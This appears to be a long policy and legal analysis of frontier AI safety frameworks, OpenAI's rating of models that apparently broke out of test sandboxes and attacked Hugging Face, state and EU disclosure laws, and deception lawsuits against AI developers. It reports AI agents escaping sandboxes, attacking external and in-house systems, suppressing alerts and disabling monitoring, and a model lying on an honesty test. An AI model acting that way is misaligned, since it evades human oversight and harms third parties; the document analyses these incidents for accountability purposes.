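| **Planning attacks:** "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | They worked out the intrusion and carried it through | Whether the strategy was new, or only the flaws |
| "against hardened targets" | OpenAI says agents can now beat "hardened production environments" | Very little |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | They were trying to pass a test, and chose to attack Hugging Face themselves | Whether a particular test task is a "high level" goal |

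Calvin told Nolan that it "looks awfully like" the model met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Johnston thought the model did meet them on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for argument. The phrase might require a more serious kind of flaw than the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about "how this threshold works."

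Johnston's doubt is serious, but it affects only the condition about finding flaws. The condition about planning attacks does not include the words "of all severity levels," and a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. The planning condition is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not define "novel." However, the neighboring column about harm gives attacks "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations, and by that standard the July attack was novel. OpenAI also found its exception in the harm column in February, so it would be awkward for the company to say now that the column has no bearing on the threshold.

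The word "model" is also ambiguous. The threshold concerns what a model can do, and in July many copies of two models were pooling their discoveries. OpenAI wrote that this took them "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone," so one could argue that no single model had shown the ability. But the framework also tells testers to use the best available "scaffolds," the software that helps a model to act, to see what an attacker could get out of it, and an attacker could run many copies at once. On balance, the critics have the stronger argument on the condition about planning attacks, though a fair reader could disagree.

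### What OpenAI has said about the rating

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. On July 28 it added to its original statement that, after completing its review, it would take the matter under the framework to its internal safety group and a committee of its board.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that it had assessed earlier models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol," as High and not Critical, but that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. It did not mention the research model that did most of the damage. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and "the first model we are designating at this level." OpenAI therefore had not designated the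 research model Critical, but it did not say in any of these statements whether it had ever rated that model or, if it had, why the model fell short of Critical.

The statement that Astra was not involved appears to be true, but a reader could also read too much into it. The technical report describes a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 by a different unreleased model from "the same family" as Astra. OpenAI points out that this model had different later training, which strongly affects how a model behaves. That distinction is fair, but a purchaser who saw only the short statement would not know about the related model or its attack.

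The evidence for Astra's rating came from specialists as well as automated tests. In the specialists' assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks. In the operating system, its attack went from an ordinary user's access to full control. This is close to the kind of severe flaw Johnston had said might be necessary. OpenAI may have been applying a stricter test than its critics, one the research model did not meet, but the company has not said so.

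### Whether OpenAI halted development

The consequence of a Critical rating looks clearer than the threshold for one. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, but continued smaller training runs. It restarted the large run on August 28, announced the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

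The delay was expensive, but it was less than a halt to all development. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when it "specified" the safeguards. The company could say it did so on August 7, when it announced its doubts about Astra and listed new controls. The framework does not describe a Critical standard, so nobody outside the company can check that list against one.

The precautionary rating causes trouble here too. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High because it could not rule out that level. In August it could not rule out Critical, and it wrote that Astra "may" have reached the level while some development continued. A precaution that requires a few extra filters is easier to take than one that stops the company's main project. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described the same problem there. He said the old policy created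 "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

### Who decides, and under which document

At OpenAI, the people under that pressure also interpret the rule. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends a rating and safeguards. Senior management makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Companies ordinarily run their policies this way, but it meant that in February the body accused of ignoring the clause was also the only one that could give an authoritative reading of it.

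Outsiders now have somewhat more access. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These evaluators may well catch a missing safeguard, but OpenAI's description of their work does not include deciding what a disputed clause means.

The document is also changing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might already be Critical.

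A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that it, and not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under California's law. It defines Tier 2 and Tier 3 in nearly the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical. But its table of tiers has no column of required safeguards, so the misalignment clause does not appear beside Tier 2, nor the instruction to halt beside Tier 3. Someone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the misalignment clause would have to show that the older Preparedness Framework was the binding document at the time.

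### The case for leaving room

OpenAI has a good defense of some of this vagueness. Nobody yet knows how to measure these abilities well, and a rigid rule could easily set the wrong answer in advance. OpenAI discloses in the framework that a rating reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document."

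Astra shows why leaving room for judgment can be sensible. The model scored 100% on a test of its ability to attack known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in its training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and brought in specialists. A threshold based only on the original test score would not have shown whether the worry was justified. In this case, judgment led OpenAI to a stricter rating, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher reports a similar argument about legislation from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, so it is arguably a strength of California's law that it doesn't define them.

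Thresholds with exact numbers can also be disputed. Gallagher describes a rule at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the rule didn't apply to a model made for coding. The result was clear, but there was still an argument about which models the rule covered.

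But the defense works better for some of the vague language than for the rest. OpenAI has good reason to keep some freedom in judging how capable a model is and how far to trust a proxy test, because those are scientific questions. Whether the misalignment safeguards depend on one condition or two is a matter of what the company meant, which it knew and could have made clear by repeating the words about autonomy in the safeguards column. Clarifying "of all severity levels" would take more work, but OpenAI could still name a scale and say whether a model has to show every level on it.

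## Laws that make developers publish and follow their documents

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly faced criticism. California, New York and the European Union have since attached legal duties to these documents. The two states mostly require developers to write a policy and follow it, while the EU sets its own duties and accepts developers' documents as evidence of compliance.

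### California

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

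A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protections that follow from them, the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and its use of outside assessors. The legislature did not set thresholds or say which protections are good enough.

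These duties concern "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

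A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A smaller developer need only give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, a way to contact the company and a few similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outsiders and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that includes all this counts as the report. The required material might fit in a few pages, so Anthropic could probably cut most of its September card and still comply.

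SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief alone doesn't protect a company.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as a large developer. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that misled the public would break the law without owing this penalty. It is also unclear how a court should count violations, such as whether a safeguard that was missing for a month counts as one violation or thirty.

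What the attorney general would have to prove depends on the kind of breach:

| Alleged breach by a large developer | What a court would have to find | Whose words matter most |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate framework | The company published none, or left out one of the ten subjects | The legislature's |
| No adequate transparency report | The report was late or lacked a required item | The legislature's |
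| Failure to report an incident | The event fits one of four definitions, and the company did not report it within 15 days of discovering it | The legislature's |
| Misleading statement | The statement was materially false or misleading, and was either unreasonable or not made in good faith | Both |
| Failure to follow the framework | The framework in force at the time required something that the company did not do | The developer's |

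A generalist court could manage the first two rows without much help, but the third is harder. "Loss of control" counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Another definition covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. California may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, even though it led the company to stop some of its training.

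In the last row, the judge has to interpret the company's own wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court that accepted the critics' reading could have relied on OpenAI's own High rating. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would also have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy.

It is not clear how a judge would choose between two such readings. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are reluctant to penalize anyone under a rule that did not give fair warning. SB 53 instructs courts to construe the act liberally, but that instruction may not extend to a document written by a company.

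A developer can also change the document. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Changing the document doesn't excuse an earlier breach, but a developer that expects to miss a commitment can withdraw it beforehand.

No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, so these questions are still untested. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders have a limited view of what the state knows. The state's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of the reports in 2027.

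### New York

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's definitions, its list of ten subjects, and its ban on misleading statements, including the ban's exception. As in California, a system card can serve as the transparency report.

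California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A general description that satisfied California's law might therefore fail New York's. A court would need some way to judge how much detail is enough, and the obvious one is to compare the framework with other companies' frameworks. Even a sufficiently detailed framework, though, could describe weak precautions.

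New York also requires confidential reports. Every three months, a large developer must send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. California requires similar summaries, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the office must agree to the change. Neither state makes the summaries public. If a company described a risk as "low" in its system card but as higher in its confidential summary, the regulator might be the only outsider able to compare the two.

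New York allows 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. That period can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. A large developer must also keep a current statement of its ownership and contacts on file with the office, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act does not give private parties a right to sue over a violation.

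To decide whether a developer breached its framework, a New York court would have to make the same findings as a Californian one, and those findings would depend just as much on the developer's wording. The main difference is that New York's office can make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could eventually ask for information in a more standard form. The law's text doesn't clearly allow the office to tell a developer what its thresholds should be.

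### The European route

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whether or not the company has promised anything. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

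To show that they comply, most leading developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its duties. Under the safety chapter, signatories send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first is a framework, in which the company defines measurable risk tiers and justifies how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The second is a model report, usually due by the time the model goes on the market.

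In the model report, the company has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much margin for error it has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. Readers need to know those conditions to tell what would make a safety claim false, and they are largely missing from the American system cards. But the Code is written for a specialist regulator that can ask follow-up questions. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a French hospital may see no more than an American one.

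The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the decision. The wording of the developer's framework matters less here than in the American states, because a company that faithfully follows an inadequate framework can still be in breach. The wording still matters because each signatory proposes its own tiers, and the Commission has said that its supervision of signatories will focus on whether they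 keep to the Code. The Commission may also find it hard to show that a tier is set too high without an agreed measure of the risk.

### Why a developer might promise less

The state laws make an ambitious framework riskier for the company that writes it. Suppose one developer promises to test its model for dangerous biological knowledge every week, and misses two weeks in a year. Another promises to test "at intervals it considers appropriate," and tests twice that year. The first developer has broken its framework despite running 50 tests, while the second probably has not. Advising the first company to copy the second would be sound legal advice about liability, but the public would be worse off if the company followed it.

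Loose wording similarly protects a company. A statement that the company "may consider" pausing development is hard to breach, and Stelling and colleagues found this kind of phrase in most frameworks even before these laws took effect. OpenAI left the safeguards column out of its framework for California, which is consistent with this incentive but doesn't show that fear of the law was the reason. Anthropic gave strategic reasons for narrowing its own commitments.

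Defenders of the laws can answer that because the frameworks are public, critics can compare them, rank them and embarrass the companies with the weakest, as Stelling and colleagues did with their scores. The California legislature relied partly on this, finding that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust." The 30-day rule helps because a company that weakens its framework has to publish a dated explanation, which critics can attack. A vague framework also doesn't excuse a misleading claim about it. If a company told the public it always pauses in the face of serious danger, but its framework said only that it "may consider" pausing, it could still be sued over the public statement.

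This answer is right as far as it goes, but I doubt that shame is a match for a lawyer's advice.

 

It works best on companies that depend on a reputation for safety, and those companies already tend to write stronger frameworks. It also depends on readers who can tell a firm commitment from a soft one, and a purchasing office is unlikely to score a dozen frameworks to learn which commitments are firm.

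### Bills that would bring in a judge

Neither state law lets an official block a model just because it is dangerous. Bills in Congress would allow this, but they differ on whether a judge decides before or after the model is blocked.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on it since its referral to two House committees. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Large developers would also need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, and loss of control would become a reportable incident even if no one was hurt. The minimum requirements could greatly reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks if the official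 insisted on measurable commitments.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. The judge would therefore review a decision already in effect and have written reasons to examine.

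Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion that California uses. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

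There is a case for involving a judge early. According to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without public explanation, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. A company that has been through this has good reason to want officials to prove their case first. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argued that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse," and compared the proposal to emergency court orders over workplace and chemical dangers. He also accepted that the bar should not be so high that nobody uses the power.

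*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Cimino's reply at length, criticizes the comparison with workplace dangers. A court can issue a temporary order against a workplace danger without notice to the employer, and mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz wants the model taken offline before the dispute is argued.

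The safety documents give some support to his side. A judge who had to decide without deference would be reading system cards, risk reports and evaluators' findings in a hurry. Phrases in them such as "low, but still not negligible" are not estimates of the chance that more than 50 people will be hurt. "Imminent" is also an awkward word for a model, whose dangerous ability may go unused for months until someone exploits it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word but defines it as a "present or impending" risk, so the Secretary could argue that the risk exists now even if no attack is close. A generalist judge can check an official's written reasons more easily than produce the first ruling on a model from the raw evidence. But an official who was wrong, or acting in bad faith, could keep a safe model off the market for weeks.

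Anthropic's draft is weaker on the quality of evidence, which would matter under either bill. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete by offering "the least bothersome audits." Hashim also reports that Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, objected that the draft would override state laws without creating a federal system able to change with the technology. Under the draft, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

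Both bills would displace state laws on frontier models, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic conceded within days that its wording on this was "not precise enough." On December 7 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) that he now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum. States could then keep stricter rules, and a developer might have to satisfy a federal regulator while still answering to California and New York for what it wrote in its framework.

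## Safety statements as false or misleading claims

The ban on deceiving customers and investors is much older than the recent duties to publish and follow a safety framework. It covers almost anything a company tells the public, including its system cards, its website and its chief executive's remarks to analysts. A plaintiff must first identify a statement specific enough to be false.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

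In a consumer-deception suit, the plaintiff must show that the company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's choice. The details vary by state. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer believed the statement. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property.

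Securities fraud is harder to prove. The investor must show a misstatement or omission that would matter to a reasonable investor, and scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or extreme recklessness about the truth. The investor must also show that the statement was connected to the trading of shares, that they relied on it, and that it caused a financial loss. To get past the first stage, the investor has to set out facts that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation, usually before seeing the company's internal records.

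Both kinds of suit fail if the statement is puffery, a boast too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) report in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* that a federal court dismissed investors' claims about the AI products of GitLab, a software company, in August 2025, partly on this ground. GitLab had often used phrases such as "we believe" and "we think," which the court took as expressions of optimism rather than fact. The investors also relied on three former employees who described poor performance, but none named a feature that fell short.

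Wording a safety claim as an opinion, with a phrase like "we believe", does not fully protect a company from liability. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it, or omits facts about its basis that investors need in order not to be misled. Much of a system card is opinion, such as Anthropic's judgment that the remaining risk from one of its models is "low, but still not negligible." A plaintiff would have little hope of proving that the risk was not low, but might have a stronger case with an internal memo in which the company's own staff called it high.

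Courts also have to decide whose understanding counts. When a company addresses a statement to a particular group, a court in a consumer case will generally ask how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A developer could therefore argue that it wrote its system card for researchers, who know that a "notable" score on a virology test isn't conclusive. That argument is weaker if the developer also refers hospitals and banks to the card, and weaker still if the card is a legally required disclosure.

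### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

The most useful ruling so far, in *Shamoon v. GM*, concerns the self-driving taxis that Cruise ran in San Francisco. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise. On October 2, 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors alleged that Cruise and GM had misled them about both the technology and the accident.

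On March 28, 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which claims could continue. FindLaw publishes her opinion under the case's later name, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. At that stage she had to assume the investors' factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Cruise lied.

Executives had called the cars "fully driverless." The investors took this to mean that the cars needed no human input, and alleged that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed the claim. She found that the companies had consistently explained the phrase to mean that nobody sat in the car ready to take over, which was true even if every allegation about the remote workers was also true. Cruise had also discussed its remote operators in its safety report, and the press had written about them.

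The executives had also said that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term from the SAE taxonomy, an engineering standard. A Level 4 system must do all of the driving within the conditions it is designed for and, when it cannot safely continue, bring the car to a stable stop in a way that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote workers directed the cars by hand 2–4% of the time, and that cars stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. Kumar reasoned that, if so, the cars plausibly failed both requirements. Cruise replied that stopping in the road can meet the second requirement. The standard allows this in some circumstances, so Kumar left the question for later.

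The use of remote workers therefore weakened only one of the two claims, although most listeners would have thought the claims meant much the same thing.

Another of the investors' claims failed because it lacked a comparison. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had allegedly said that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. The investors calculated that if all American drivers crashed at Cruise's rate, they would hit children more than 27 times a day, but they gave no figure for how often human drivers actually hit children. AI developers often say that a new model is safer than the last one. To challenge such a statement, a plaintiff would need comparable data on both models, which often only the developer has.

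The scienter requirement narrowed the case further. Kumar let the Level 4 claim continue against Cruise and two of its executives, Kyle Vogt and Wayne West, who had allegedly received monthly figures on how often remote workers intervened. She dismissed the claim against Barra, who also chaired Cruise's board. Barra had received quarterly reports and general updates on the technology, but the investors had not shown that she saw the figures that would have contradicted her.

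In February 2026, Judge Kumar dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers. GM and its executives had not made the statements still at issue. At the start of June, the investors were still asking the judge to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. No court has yet decided whether Cruise's cars were Level 4.

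### What a definition does to a safety claim

The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants courts to use technical safety documents. A generalist judge read an engineering standard, picked out two requirements and compared them with what had allegedly happened on the road. She could do this because an outside body had written the requirements down and both sides accepted them.

In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), lawyers who advise companies, recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because a court is less likely to measure such language against an industry or statutory definition. In their January article, Pao and colleagues had predicted that companies would drift toward less precise descriptions, a change they called "unfortunate but foreseeable."

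The ruling supports this advice less clearly than it seems to. The January article treats "fully driverless" as puffery, but Kumar gave the phrase a definite meaning and found that nothing the investors alleged contradicted it. Cruise won on that phrase because its explanations had been consistent. Plain language isn't always safe either. Dan Ammann, an earlier chief executive of Cruise, had said the cars operated with "the human out of the loop," and Kumar held that an investor could reasonably take this to mean that no humans were involved. The investors' claim about that statement failed only because they hadn't shown that Ammann knew otherwise.

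A company could therefore protect itself by explaining what it means by a term wherever it uses it, which would also help readers. Pao and colleagues recommend something close to this in their June article, advising companies to give each term the same meaning in every document. But a cautious lawyer may find it easier to delete a term than to make sure the whole company uses it consistently.

AI has no equivalent of the SAE standard. The table compares "Level 4" with four statements that developers have made about their models.

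| Statement | Who fixes its meaning | What might make it false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's cars have "Level 4" autonomy | An engineering body | Remote workers did part of the driving |
| OpenAI's Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one test | OpenAI, in describing the test | OpenAI's records show another result |
| Anthropic ran all its biology evaluations on the final Mythos 5.1 | Ordinary English | Some scores came from an earlier version |
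| Mythos 5.1 does not cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic did not believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
| The remaining risk is "low, but still not negligible" | Nobody | Anthropic privately thought the risk was high |

The statement about the evaluations is wrong as written, and it shows why Pao and colleagues tell companies to look for words such as "all" and "every." It would still be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because Anthropic corrects it two pages later and the *Cruise* ruling suggests that a court would read the two pages together. A consumer court might be less forgiving if the company put the broad claim in an advertisement and the correction in a 210-page card.

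CB-2 is the harder case, because Anthropic has no fixed rule for deciding whether a model has crossed it. A court could use the definition to understand the claim and still be unable to say that the claim was wrong. If several developers adopted the same threshold and the same test, the claim would be much more like "Level 4."

The doubts that developers admit in their cards also help them in securities cases. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving technology, partly because Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex and still changing. The warnings made it harder to infer fraud from missed deadlines, according to Pao and colleagues. An AI developer's hedges about uncertain tests could do the same, but they would help less against California's attorney general, who needn't prove an intent to deceive.

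### The suits against AI developers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first page does not cite SB 53, though a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

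In his introduction, Bonta summarizes several assurances that he says OpenAI gave the public, and alleges that they were misleading:

- **Appropriate safeguards throughout development.** This is the closest to puffery, because almost any company could say it of almost any precaution.
- **Robust monitoring.** "Robust" is vague too, but a court might treat the claim as factual if nobody was reading the alerts. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.
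- **Secure test environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to keep the models in.** The models got out, which shows that this sandbox was not strong enough. Bonta would still have to show that the assurance was misleading when OpenAI gave it, and he alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were insufficient.
- **Strict control and constant oversight of experiments.** This is the easiest to test. Bonta says that, by its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

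These are Bonta's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words will matter. The investors in the *Cruise* case claimed that Barra had described the human driver as already removed. Kumar read the transcript and found that Barra had said Cruise was "piloting or testing" vehicles without a driver, so the argument failed.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's later disclosure, made in October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosure is good evidence about the monitoring, but it counts against an earlier assurance only if the weakness already existed when OpenAI gave that assurance. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of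 all the incidents. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct he calls risky.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. These points don't show whether the earlier assurances were true, but they may be relevant to what a judge should order OpenAI to do now.

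Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12, also under the Unfair Competition Law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they instead rely on the developers' warnings about AI and say that the developers "are not wrong." The warnings they quote include Sam Altman's 2015 description of superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Dario Amodei's estimate last year of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." The nonprofits allege that the companies have no reliable way to control the systems they are building, and they want a court to stop them.

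A puffery defense is little help here, because the plaintiffs are using the statements to show what the companies knew. But several of the statements are weaker evidence because they are forecasts from interviews or blog posts, and they concern AI in general rather than any product. "Really, really badly" is also no easier to measure than "low." The companies can fairly argue, too, that if courts treated every warning as an admission, companies would have a reason to stop warning people.

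Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. The counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. On the testing behind one safety claim, Florida says that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week, that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer, and that the company's own team later called the process "squeezed," according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If that is right, an accurate report of the results could still mislead a reader who assumed that the company had tested for as long as its staff wanted.

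Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge is that it made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states challenge the claim that the product is "trustworthy and reliable," which is probably puffery by itself. They also challenge a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which someone with the company's records could check, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. The ratings come closest to "Level 4" of anything in these suits, because app stores publish criteria for them. Boone reports that OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

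All of these remain allegations, and no court has yet decided whether any of the statements was false.

### One risk, two audiences

A plaintiff can sometimes test a company's statement against what the company told someone else, without needing an outside standard. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise gave the press a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and talking points that omitted the dragging. It disclosed the truth to some regulators but withheld the full video from others. Kumar allowed this claim to continue against Cruise and Vogt, who had insisted on approving every statement. Cruise separately admitted filing a false report in a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

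Cruise had argued that what it told the press had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares. Kumar disagreed, because investment analysts would have considered those statements. She cited an earlier case that treated technical information in medical journals as connected to share trading if analysts used the journals to study drug companies. A system card could be connected to share trading for the same reason, even if the developer wrote it for researchers.

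The new disclosure laws will produce more records to compare. Pao and colleagues give the example of a company whose transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the reporting covers every system built on them. They also cite a new Connecticut law requiring large developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports on catastrophic risk. Barra escaped the Level 4 claim because nothing showed that she had seen the relevant facts, and executives who receive these summaries will find it harder to use that defence.

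Anthropic now describes its risks to investors as well as researchers. It has applied to sell shares to the public, and on November 10 it amended its registration statement, which describes the company to potential buyers. The nonprofits quote a passage about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" and say Anthropic warns that the harm could be so great that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk.

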